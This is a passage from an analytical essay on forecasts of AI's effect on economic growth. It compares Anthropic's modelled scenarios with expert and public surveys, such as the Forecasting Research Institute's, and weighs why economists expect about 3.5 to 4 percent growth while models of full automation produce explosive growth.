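| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because companies add capital. When AI takes over a task completely, companies buy computers and other equipment to replace the worker. The extreme scenario assumes that 90 percent of AI use replaces workers this way, compared with half in the modest scenario. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would have without AI, and this extra capital adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP does.

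The results therefore depend on how quickly investors respond. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price companies pay to use it, which is more than past saving would support over five years. They reason that computing equipment can be financed on world markets and installed in only a year or two. If the response were 1 percent instead of 3, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent instead of 32.

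The 15.4 percent applies only to the last year. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10 percent a year. Growth is this high because AI's share of all work rises about 21-fold in three and a half years. If the same 32 percent gain took 20 years, AI would add only about 1.4 points a year. Potlogea and Ho's results depend on speed in the same way.

Even the extreme scenario falls well short of explosive growth, and it covers only the United States. The boom would also be temporary. If AI did all cognitive work and the gain per task stayed at 0.80, the paper's equations imply output of about 3.6 times its level without AI, once workers and capital had adjusted. At 30 percent annual growth, output would reach that point from its 2030 level in about four years. The gain could grow further only if AI kept getting cheaper or better, or took over physical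 work.

The model leaves out physical work by design and assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the extreme scenario, displaced office workers have to look for jobs as electricians or nurses, and many spend a long time unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 percent higher. Workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

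Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They say that current data cannot rule out any of them, and most of the inputs for 2030 are assumptions. The paper also comes from an AI company that gains if investors and governments take a boom seriously, which is a reason to be careful with the extreme figure. But the model is not biased towards a boom, since anyone who enters Acemoglu's inputs gets a small effect.

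Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists unresolved criticisms from economists outside the company who read an early draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

### What the public's answers imply

The paper also reports an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults by the polling company Morning Consult. The pollsters asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how much it would do alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs.

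The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would manage six of the eight tasks, people would use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent a year in 2030. Growth in the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. According to Anthropic, about a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

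These growth rates come from a model that uses the survey answers, and respondents were not asked to forecast growth themselves. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed to run the model. Their answers about AI's abilities also depend on how the question is asked. In answers about a list of tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same group said 27 percent. The lower figure would imply that AI could do about 17 percent of all work, which is below even the modest scenario.

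People may overlook how AI could change their own jobs. They may also know that a job involves much more than a list of tasks suggests. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the closeness of its results to the substantial scenario is weak evidence for that scenario.

### Why does research add so little?

In the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. This seems surprisingly small given the four-sector model that Korinek wrote with Davidson and colleagues, in which automating 8 percent of all tasks is enough to double long-run growth and automating 13 percent can make it explode.

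The figure is small because, in the Anthropic model, the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so research input rises only as much as GDP does. In the extreme scenario, that is about a third. A third more research raises the growth rate of ideas by less than a third, because ideas get harder to find. Ideas therefore grow by 2.02 percent a year in 2030 instead of 1.67 percent. Over a few years, these differences add up to 0.6 percent.

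If research input were permanently a third higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. Most of that gain would come long after 2030.

If AI instead multiplied research directly, ten times the research input for four years would raise the stock of ideas by about 39 percent in the same equation. The equation doesn't show whether AI could supply that much research. Korinek and colleagues say that physical tasks hold research back in their model.

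In the four-sector model, AI also improves through its own research, whereas in the Anthropic model the user sets AI's 2030 capabilities in advance and new ideas don't affect them. To represent an intelligence explosion, the user would therefore have to enter a larger share of tasks or a larger gain per task. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

The 0.6 percent thus measures only what a richer economy's larger research budget adds to general technology over a few years, so it is poor evidence that automated research would have little effect. The paper calls its research effects a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

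### Which AI do they have in mind?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between high and low estimates largely to the fact that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. The paper adds that the low estimates cover only recent models, such as GPT-4, and not future ones.

That explains much of the difference between Acemoglu's and Aschenbrenner's projections. Acemoglu asks what companies will save by using tools like those of 2023 for existing work, while Aschenbrenner asks what would happen if machines could do all work, including research and building more machines. Both could be right about the AI they describe. Acemoglu's formula cannot test Aschenbrenner's claim, because it measures a one-off saving and leaves out machines that multiply or improve themselves. Aschenbrenner's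 argument gives no reason to expect much growth from AI that only helps people with some of their tasks.

Acemoglu's figure becomes less informative as AI improves, because it rests on evidence about tools that are now several years out of date. AI agents can already complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone defending a low forecast now also has to argue that AI will stop improving or that better AI will be slow to change the economy.

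The second argument is the stronger one. According to Michigan Public, the Anthropic economists say that AI experts generally project a faster spread of AI than economists do. History supports the economists. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Factories had to replace their machines and sometimes their buildings to make good use of electric motors. Software can spread much faster than electricity did, but robots and power stations probably cannot.

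Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They pointed out that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario reaches that rate in 2030, since its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic figure, equal to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. This shows how fast growth would have to be in that scenario, though reaching that rate for one year is far easier than sustaining it for 15.

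New data could soon narrow the range. Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. In the paper's modest scenario, AI would be involved in about 1.9 percent of all work by mid-2027, compared with 2.8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. Those gaps are large enough to measure, but it may take longer to tell the scenarios apart by GDP, because most of the difference in output comes after 2027 and a recession could hide the early signs.

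## What growth do economists and forecasters expect?

Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion than a few prominent projections because many people answer the same question. In recent surveys, the median economist, AI specialist and professional-grade forecaster all expect US growth of 2.5 to 3 percent a year. If they assume that AI will outperform people at most work by 2030, their forecasts for the late 2040s rise to between 3.5 and about 6 percent.

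Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed of these surveys in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Open Philanthropy funded both the survey and Davidson's earlier report. Two of the economists behind the survey, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have also written about models of explosive growth.

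### Who answered

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions over a few years, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting growth 25 years ahead.

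Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got 147 complete responses, or 3 percent, of which they kept 121. The economists who responded were younger, less prominent and more likely to work in Europe than the invited group as a whole.

| Economists | Took part | All invited |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |

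To compensate, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented continents and levels of experience. One economist could count up to 13 times as much as another. The weighting left the economists' overall growth forecast at 2.5 percent but lowered their forecast for the late 2040s with very advanced AI from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. More experienced and North American economists therefore seem to expect somewhat less growth from such AI. Weighting cannot correct for the possibility that economists willing to spend eight hours on AI think differently from those who ignored the invitation.

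### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents forecast average US GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049. They first gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours; load a dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% |
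| Moderate | Almost all software jobs of up to five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance software engineer; do years of research in days or months; work in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Under these definitions, AI has an ability only if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The scenarios describe what AI could do, and respondents could assume that companies would take much longer to use it.

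Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. Economists differed widely, with a quarter putting it at 6.7 percent or less and another quarter at 20 percent or more. Their answers were not entirely independent of earlier opinion, because they had read in the question that a panel of experts in June 2025 expected about 22 percent of future experts to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030.

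Parts of the slow scenario already look too slow, since AI agents can handle day-long software projects four years before the scenario's date. Building robots that can work in any home is much harder. But even if the median economist were certain of the rapid scenario, they would expect only 3.5 percent growth, far below 30 percent.

### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast. The last column shows the typical respondent's own uncertainty in the rapid scenario, from the median 10th-percentile answer to the median 90th-percentile answer.

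| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Range, 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues report a growth forecast of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario. That figure combines forecasts from economists and AI experts, so it is higher than the forecast from economists alone.

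The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative about very advanced AI than those for the late 2020s, because AI in the rapid scenario reaches its full abilities only by the end of 2030. By 2045, companies would have had about 15 years to use it. For the late 2040s, economists expect growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.8 percent in the moderate one. They expect growth to be 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, while AI experts expect a difference of 2.7 points.

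Growth of 3.5 percent would still be fast by recent American standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, notes that the United States has had no ten-year period of faster growth since 1992–2001. Economists expect this growth in the rapid scenario even though they also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent now to 55 percent by 2050.

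Under the economists' forecasts, US output in 2050 would be 25 percent higher in the rapid scenario ($54.7 trillion) than otherwise ($43.7 trillion). If the economy instead grew by 30 percent a year from 2025, it would pass $54.7 trillion by about 2028.

The economists' forecasts also fall short of some lower thresholds for transformative AI. In the rapid scenario, they expect TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, up from about 1 percent now but well below the 4 to 6.5 percent implied by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition.

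Even so, the economists are more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025 to 2029 with nine others. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s, only two other forecasts were available, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The Conference Board, a business research group, expects growth to average 1.9 percent from 2025 to 2039, with AI as a positive influence, according to Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* (2025).

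### How likely is growth above 10 percent?

Median forecasts don't show that some respondents think a boom is possible. To include those respondents' views, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts and averaged the curves within each group. The next table shows each group's combined probability of annual growth above 10 percent.

| Group | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, rapid |
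|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.8% | 2.0% | 7.4% |

Most of the 5 percent comes from a minority of economists. The fitted curves are normal distributions, so a typical economist's range of 1 to 7 percent implies less than a 1 percent chance that growth will exceed 10 percent. The AI experts are more divided. At least a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. A quarter also put at least a one-in-ten chance on growth of about 16 percent or more.

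Normal curves may understate the chance of very fast growth. They are symmetrical, but the typical economist's upper limit is further from the central forecast than the lower limit. They also give almost no probability to outcomes far from the centre. The published charts stop at 10 percent growth, so they do not show how much probability the groups gave to 30 percent. Karger and colleagues report only that no group forecast anything like Davidson's tenfold increase.

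The researchers' data checks probably had little effect on this result. The researchers asked experts to recheck growth forecasts above 30 percent or below −2 percent in case of typing errors, but let them keep their answers. They also asked about answers that seemed inconsistent, and excluded any overall forecast that lay outside the same person's range of scenario forecasts. Together, the checks lowered the superforecasters' median forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario from 4.5 to 4.0 percent and left the economists' at 3.5 percent.

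The choice of dates matters more. A boom that began in 2032 and ended in 2044 would fall between the two forecast periods, and one that began in 2060 would come after both. Davidson asks whether explosive growth will happen at any time before 2100, which should be more likely than very fast growth in a particular five-year period. The survey also covers only the United States. Its results are strong evidence that few economists expect a boom by 2050, but weaker evidence about what they expect for the world over the century.

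Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it will arrive. They might therefore still disagree even if they became more confident in AI progress.

### A second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. The respondents included 54 economists, 126 AI experts from industry and policy, 51 computer scientists, about 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public.

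The table compares median answers from the original survey and the panel. The growth figures are for 2045 to 2049 in the rapid scenario.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario, survey | Chance, panel | Growth, survey | Growth, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
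| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The panel's economists considered rapid AI progress twice as likely as the economists in the original survey did, but their growth forecast for that scenario was only half a percentage point higher. The panel answered near the end of the original survey period, so some of the difference in probability could reflect newer AI systems. It could also reflect differences in who was surveyed.

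The similar growth forecasts are some evidence that the low response rate did not distort the original results much. But both surveys used the same scenarios and questions, so an error caused by the wording would appear in both.

### What about the rest of the world?

In a later round, held from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the panel looked beyond the United States and forecast growth separately for advanced economies and for emerging and developing ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results.

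| Economies | Recent growth | Median expert's forecast for 2050, rapid scenario | Growth with a one-in-ten chance of being reached or exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | About 2% a year over two decades | 5% | 10% |
| Emerging and developing | 4.4% in 2025 | About 6% | 11% |

World growth is a weighted average of the two, so these forecasts imply growth of between 5 and 6 percent whatever the weights. That would be almost twice the average since 1900, but about a fifth of Davidson's threshold.

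The experts expect AI to raise growth more in rich countries than in poorer ones. Growth in advanced economies would more than double, while growth in poorer countries would only return to the nearly 6 percent they averaged in the 2000s. Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20 percent growth in the developing world is far above the growth rate that the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance.

The same round suggests that GDP might not capture much of what people gain from AI. Panel members predicted how much the average American chatbot user would want in return for giving up AI. The median expert forecast was about $450 a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 a month in 2030 if progress is rapid.

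If 135 million Americans, about half of those aged 16 and over, used AI in both years, the increase would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, or nearly 6 percent of current US GDP. Spread over four years, that is about 1.4 percentage points a year, more than the rapid scenario adds to the economists' GDP forecasts for the late 2020s.

Such valuations are rough at best. A few heavy users can raise the average a great deal, and similar experiments in 2019 produced a value of more than $17,000 a year per person for search engines. Even if the valuations were accurate, the gain would be far too small to raise growth from 3 percent to 30 percent.

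### Polls without growth rates

Other polls cover more prominent economists but use vaguer questions. In late 2025, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its US and European panels of leading economists whether adopting AI would substantially increase growth in real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Clark Center's *AI and Growth* gives the results, weighted toward more confident answers.

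| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

The statement does not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed with it and thought productivity growth would more likely than not rise by at least half a percentage point. An economist who expected explosive growth would also have agreed. The poll shows that few leading economists rule out a noticeable effect, but it gives almost no evidence about the chance of a tenfold rise.

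Some of the comments explain the uncertainty. Acemoglu wrote that applications that could raise growth substantially did not exist yet and would take time to spread through complex organisations. Pete Klenow of Stanford, in comments that the Clark Center published with the US poll, wrote that stock market investors seemed to expect faster growth.

The European panel had answered a similar question earlier, about growth in the two decades after AI's first ten years of use. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, 17 of the 39 economists who responded expected a substantial increase, 21 were uncertain and one, Nicholas Bloom, strongly disagreed. Bloom, who led the research on whether ideas are getting harder to find, argued that growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many remarkable inventions, and that ten years was too short for any invention to change GDP.

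The panel was even less sure whether AI would raise growth substantially more than the internet had. Thirty-one of the 39 were uncertain, five agreed and three disagreed. Blanchard was uncertain on both questions but had become more optimistic by the later poll.

*Chief Economists Caution on Trade Policy Shocks, AI Risks, and Growth* reports that 81 percent of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2025 expected AI to add between 0 and 10 percentage points to global GDP over the next decade. If this means the total rise in output by the end of the decade, the top of the range is about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year.

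### Growth to 2100

In an older survey that Davidson cites, growth experts forecast average growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100. Their combined forecast was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

A short boom can be hard to see in a 90-year average. If income per person grew by 30 percent a year for one decade and by 2.1 percent a year in the other eight, the average would be about 4.9 percent, which is two and a half standard deviations above the central forecast. If the experts' uncertainty followed a normal curve, they would put the chance of an average that high at about 0.6 percent, whereas Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 30 percent.

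The comparison is rough because the experts did not forecast a boom directly, and a normal curve assigns little probability to events without historical precedent. They also answered before the recent advances in AI. But economists who have seen those advances, and who assume much larger ones by 2030, still give a median forecast of 3.5 to 4 percent growth for the United States in the late 2040s.

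## Why do the surveys and the models disagree?

The median economist forecasts growth of 3.5 to 4 percent a year even with very advanced AI, while many models of full automation produce 30 percent or more. Part of this gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. The rest is a real disagreement, mostly about how much work people will still be doing in 2050.

### Different questions

| | Davidson's estimate | Models of full automation | Survey, rapid scenario |
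|---|---|---|---|
| Area | World | Usually a single closed economy | United States |
| Period | Any time before 2100 | After machines take over the work | Averages for 2025–29 and 2045–49 |
| Assumption about AI | None, so it includes the chance that such AI never arrives | Machines do all or nearly all work | AI can outperform people at most work by the end of 2030, but companies may not use it |
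| Result | 30% chance of growth above 30% | Growth of about 18% to 77% a year | Median forecast of 3.5% among economists |

The 30 percent figure is the threshold for explosive growth, whereas the 3.5 percent figure is a median forecast. Davidson considers explosive growth less likely than not. His probabilities imply a median outcome in which world output per person grows by an average of 1.5 to 5 percent a year to 2100. The growth experts he cites expect 2.1 percent, which is within that range. When forecasts don't have to assume anything about AI, the two sides differ mainly on how likely an extreme outcome is.

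The length of the period matters too. A single year above 30 percent would meet Davidson's definition, although he estimates more than ten such years. In the survey, one year at 30 percent and four at 3 percent would count as average growth of 7.9 percent. Geography can have the opposite effect. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 30 percent while other countries grew by 3 percent, world growth would be only about 10 percent.

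Asking what each side expects once very capable AI exists allows a more direct comparison. Davidson gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if AI can do anything a skilled remote worker can. Suppose such AI arrives by 2030, any boom brings ten years of 30 percent growth, growth is 3 percent in all other years, and the United States keeps pace with the world. If a boom is equally likely to begin any time from 2030 to 2090, his estimate implies about a 12 percent chance that US growth will average more than 10 percent in 2045–49. If the range ends in 2060 instead, the chance is about 24 percent.

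The surveyed economists' combined probability of such growth in the rapid scenario was 5 percent, and the AI experts' was about 10 percent. By this rough comparison, Davidson's probability of a boom is two to five times the economists' and at most about twice the AI experts'. The disagreement is substantial, but much smaller than the difference between 4 and 30 percent suggests.

### Who does the work in 2050?

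Karger and colleagues also asked about work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The economists' median forecasts are 6 percent for unemployment and 45 percent for workers' share of business income, down from 55 percent in 2025. Even in the AI experts' median forecast, workers receive 40 percent.

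These forecasts describe an economy that uses a great deal of AI but still depends on people. In many of the growth models, such an economy would not grow explosively, because growth accelerates only if S + r > 1. If all income that doesn't go to workers goes to inputs that can accumulate, the economists' forecast gives an S of 0.55. With r at 0.32, S + r is 0.87 under the economists' forecast and 0.92 under the AI experts' forecast. Workers' share of income would have to fall below 32 percent for growth to accelerate.

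The economists' growth forecasts are therefore compatible with the models' mathematics. The economists mainly reject the premise that machines will do nearly all the work by 2050. This is still surprising, because companies would have had about 15 years to adopt AI that is as reliable as human professionals and costs no more.

Growth also depends on how fast the change happens. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' share falls just as far, but in four years instead of 25, so growth is much faster.

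### How the survey measured disagreement

Karger and colleagues broke down the variance (spread) of the growth forecasts to find out whether experts disagree more about AI or about its effects. They used the normal curves they had fitted to each person's forecasts, overall and for the rapid scenario. Since the overall forecast should be a weighted average of the scenarios, they could calculate what each person implicitly expected in the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They left out contradictory answers, which removed about 16 percent of the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s.

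The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance in growth forecasts for 2045–49.

| Source of variance | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 65.1% | 78.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
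| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, and much less about whether it will arrive.

The method can produce the opposite result. In an invented example from the paper, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect growth of around 2 percent otherwise. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within them accounts for 3 percent.

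The real survey gave a different result largely because economists expect rapid AI to add so little to growth. The middle half of their estimates of the probability of rapid AI spans about 13 percentage points. That difference changes expected growth by only 0.13 points if rapid AI adds about 1 percentage point to growth, but would change it by 3.6 points if rapid AI added 27. The finding therefore applies to people who expect modest effects, and might not hold among those who expect a boom.

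The headline conclusion also needs a qualification, because much of the measured disagreement is about growth in scenarios where AI makes less progress by 2030. Of the 19.4 percent in the economists' column, only 7.0 points come from the rapid scenario, and 12.4 come from the slow and moderate ones. For AI experts, the split is 6.7 and 24.4 points.

Karger and colleagues also capped the combined distributions at 10 percent growth to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. Forecasts of 12 percent and 50 percent therefore counted the same. The cap doesn't affect the median forecasts, but it hides differences among the people who expect the fastest growth.

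### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about its present economic impact, how quickly it will spread or how well its products can replace human services.

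Cunningham's account fits the best-known projections, since Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner had very different AI in mind, but it fits the survey less well. When respondents had to assume the same AI in 2030, they still disagreed about growth, and their median forecast stayed far below the models' results. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher overall growth than the rest. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel considered rapid progress more likely, but they also expected little more growth from it.

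But the scenarios specify what AI can do only as of the end of 2030, so respondents had to decide what it would be able to do by 2045. One economist expected all three scenarios to have reached the rapid level of ability by 2050. Another expected AI to level off at some point, and thought its state in 2030 would reveal little about 2050. The breakdown counts such differences as disagreement about economics, although they are partly disagreement about AI.

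Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people could imagine different AI within the same scenario. One might picture progress just past the threshold for "rapid", and another progress far beyond it. They think this had a limited effect, because the written answers showed a fairly consistent pattern. People who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that people had similar pictures of AI in 2030, but it doesn't show that they agreed about the following 15 years.

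The survey is therefore good evidence against Cunningham's view for the late 2020s, but for the late 2040s it cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. A boom seems more plausible in that later period, so his explanation could still account for much of the long-run gap.

### Why did economists expect so little?

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and the researchers used language models and manual checks to identify the most common reasons. When economists explained why powerful AI would raise growth only modestly, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Other common reasons were trade wars, climate change, ageing populations, lower immigration, and limits on energy, chips and data centres. For the rapid scenario, some added that large numbers of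 people leaving the workforce, social unrest or a catastrophe could reduce output.

Superforecasters were the only group that relied on historical growth trends more than on anything else. AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention a possible investment bubble.

Some of these reasons can explain only a small part of the gap. An ageing population might lower growth from 3 to 2 percent, but in the models machines replace the missing workers. Limits on energy and chips are more relevant because they restrict the number of machines. Slow adoption is the most important reason, but adoption would have to stay slow for a long time to explain a forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. One economist noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity, but did not expect AI to spread that slowly.

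Another economist reasoned that if companies adopted AI mainly between 2040 and 2045, most of the easy gains would be over by the second forecast period, and growth could be low again even if there had been a boom earlier. This argument assumes that AI gives the economy a one-off lift, whereas in the models of full automation, fast growth continues after adoption.

A few answers were far more extreme than the medians. One superforecaster saw a 40 percent chance of human extinction if developers built artificial general intelligence, and entered −100 percent growth as the low forecast. An economist entered the same low figure for the late 2040s and 20 percent as the best case. Another thought that limits on consumption, natural resources and politics would keep sustainable growth below about 20 percent. A group with a moderate median can therefore include people who expect AI to have enormous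 effects, though the typical economist's range was far narrower.

### The case for the forecasters

Past growth strongly supports a cautious forecast, since electrification, cars and computers all arrived during 150 years of steady American growth. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In the rapid scenario, economists expect TFP to grow 1.5 points faster in the late 2040s than it does now, more than twice that boost.

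Their GDP forecast is also high by historical standards. The US economy grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year during the postwar boom from 1951 to 1973, but the population was also growing faster than it does today. Growth of 3.5 percent with a slowly growing population could therefore mean similar or larger gains per person.

Predictions of a sharp break have a poor record. The date when von Foerster predicted world population would become infinite has passed, and Roodman's curve implied about twice the actual growth of world output in 2019. In both cases, extrapolating recent trends would have been more accurate than using an accelerating curve.

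This record is good evidence against expecting a boom simply because growth accelerated in the distant past. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly all human work, since every earlier technology left people with essential tasks. A forecaster who relies on the last 150 years has to assume either that AI will also leave people with essential tasks or that replacing people will take a very long time.

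### Were the experts well placed to judge?

Davidson had three reservations about the older survey of growth experts, who were at least 90 percent confident that average growth to 2100 would stay below 5 percent. The experts did not specialise in long-run growth forecasting, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey included growth data for the twentieth century but nothing about the acceleration of growth over a much longer period or about advanced AI. It also had no questions about outcomes the experts considered less than 10 percent likely.

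The newer survey partly addresses the second reservation by describing very capable AI in detail. Economists who read those descriptions still forecast modest growth, so a failure to consider such AI cannot be the whole explanation. But the survey displayed recent growth data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied too heavily on those data. The third reservation still has some force, because the highest growth rate respondents gave was one they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of exceeding, so we learn little about what they would expect beyond that point.

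The experts may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The survey's background questions cited an August 2025 METR estimate that the best AI model succeeded in half of its attempts at software tasks about two hours long. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish day-long tasks, which is about what the slow scenario describes for software by the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI also rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, yet AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics.

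AI has probably passed the slow scenario in software and mathematics four years early. Economists had given that scenario a 39 percent chance and superforecasters 45 percent. Robotics is far behind. The moderate scenario requires cars that can drive anywhere a person can and robots that can load a dishwasher in any American home, and neither exists yet. If that is still so in 2030, experts could still choose the slow scenario as the best overall match.

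Correcting this error would barely change the economists' growth forecasts. Weighting their median forecasts for the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives growth of about 2.6 percent for the late 2040s. Ruling out the slow scenario and keeping the relative probabilities of the other two would raise that to only about 3.0 percent. Underestimating AI progress before 2030 therefore explains little of the gap. The larger question is whether the economists also underestimated AI progress after 2030 and its effect on the economy.

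### A superforecaster's objections

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in both surveys, thinks they did. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he reports giving rapid progress a 49 percent chance, the highest of any superforecaster. He forecast that the US economy would grow by 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a range of 11 to 85 percent. Over 20 years, output would rise about 260-fold at 32 percent growth and eightfold at 11 percent.

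McCluskey expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress before then is moderate or rapid, so the scenarios changed his timetable by only a couple of years. He suspects that many other participants imagined AI advancing until 2030 and then stopping. The economist who expected AI to level off gives this some support, but others expected progress to continue and still gave low forecasts.

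McCluskey also questions who answered the survey. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 people from the AI industry before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed it. He suggests that employees who expected the largest effects may have been least willing to take time away from their work. The second panel, which included 126 AI experts, is a partial check on this. A quarter of these experts expected growth of 11 percent or more in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, but the group's median forecast was still far below McCluskey's.

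His strongest objection is to treating AI's abilities and its adoption as separate questions. Existing companies have historically taken a long time to reorganise around a new technology. If AI could start and run companies, its adoption might not depend on that reorganisation, because new firms staffed mostly by AI could compete with the old ones. The decades that factories took to install electric motors would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI would spread.

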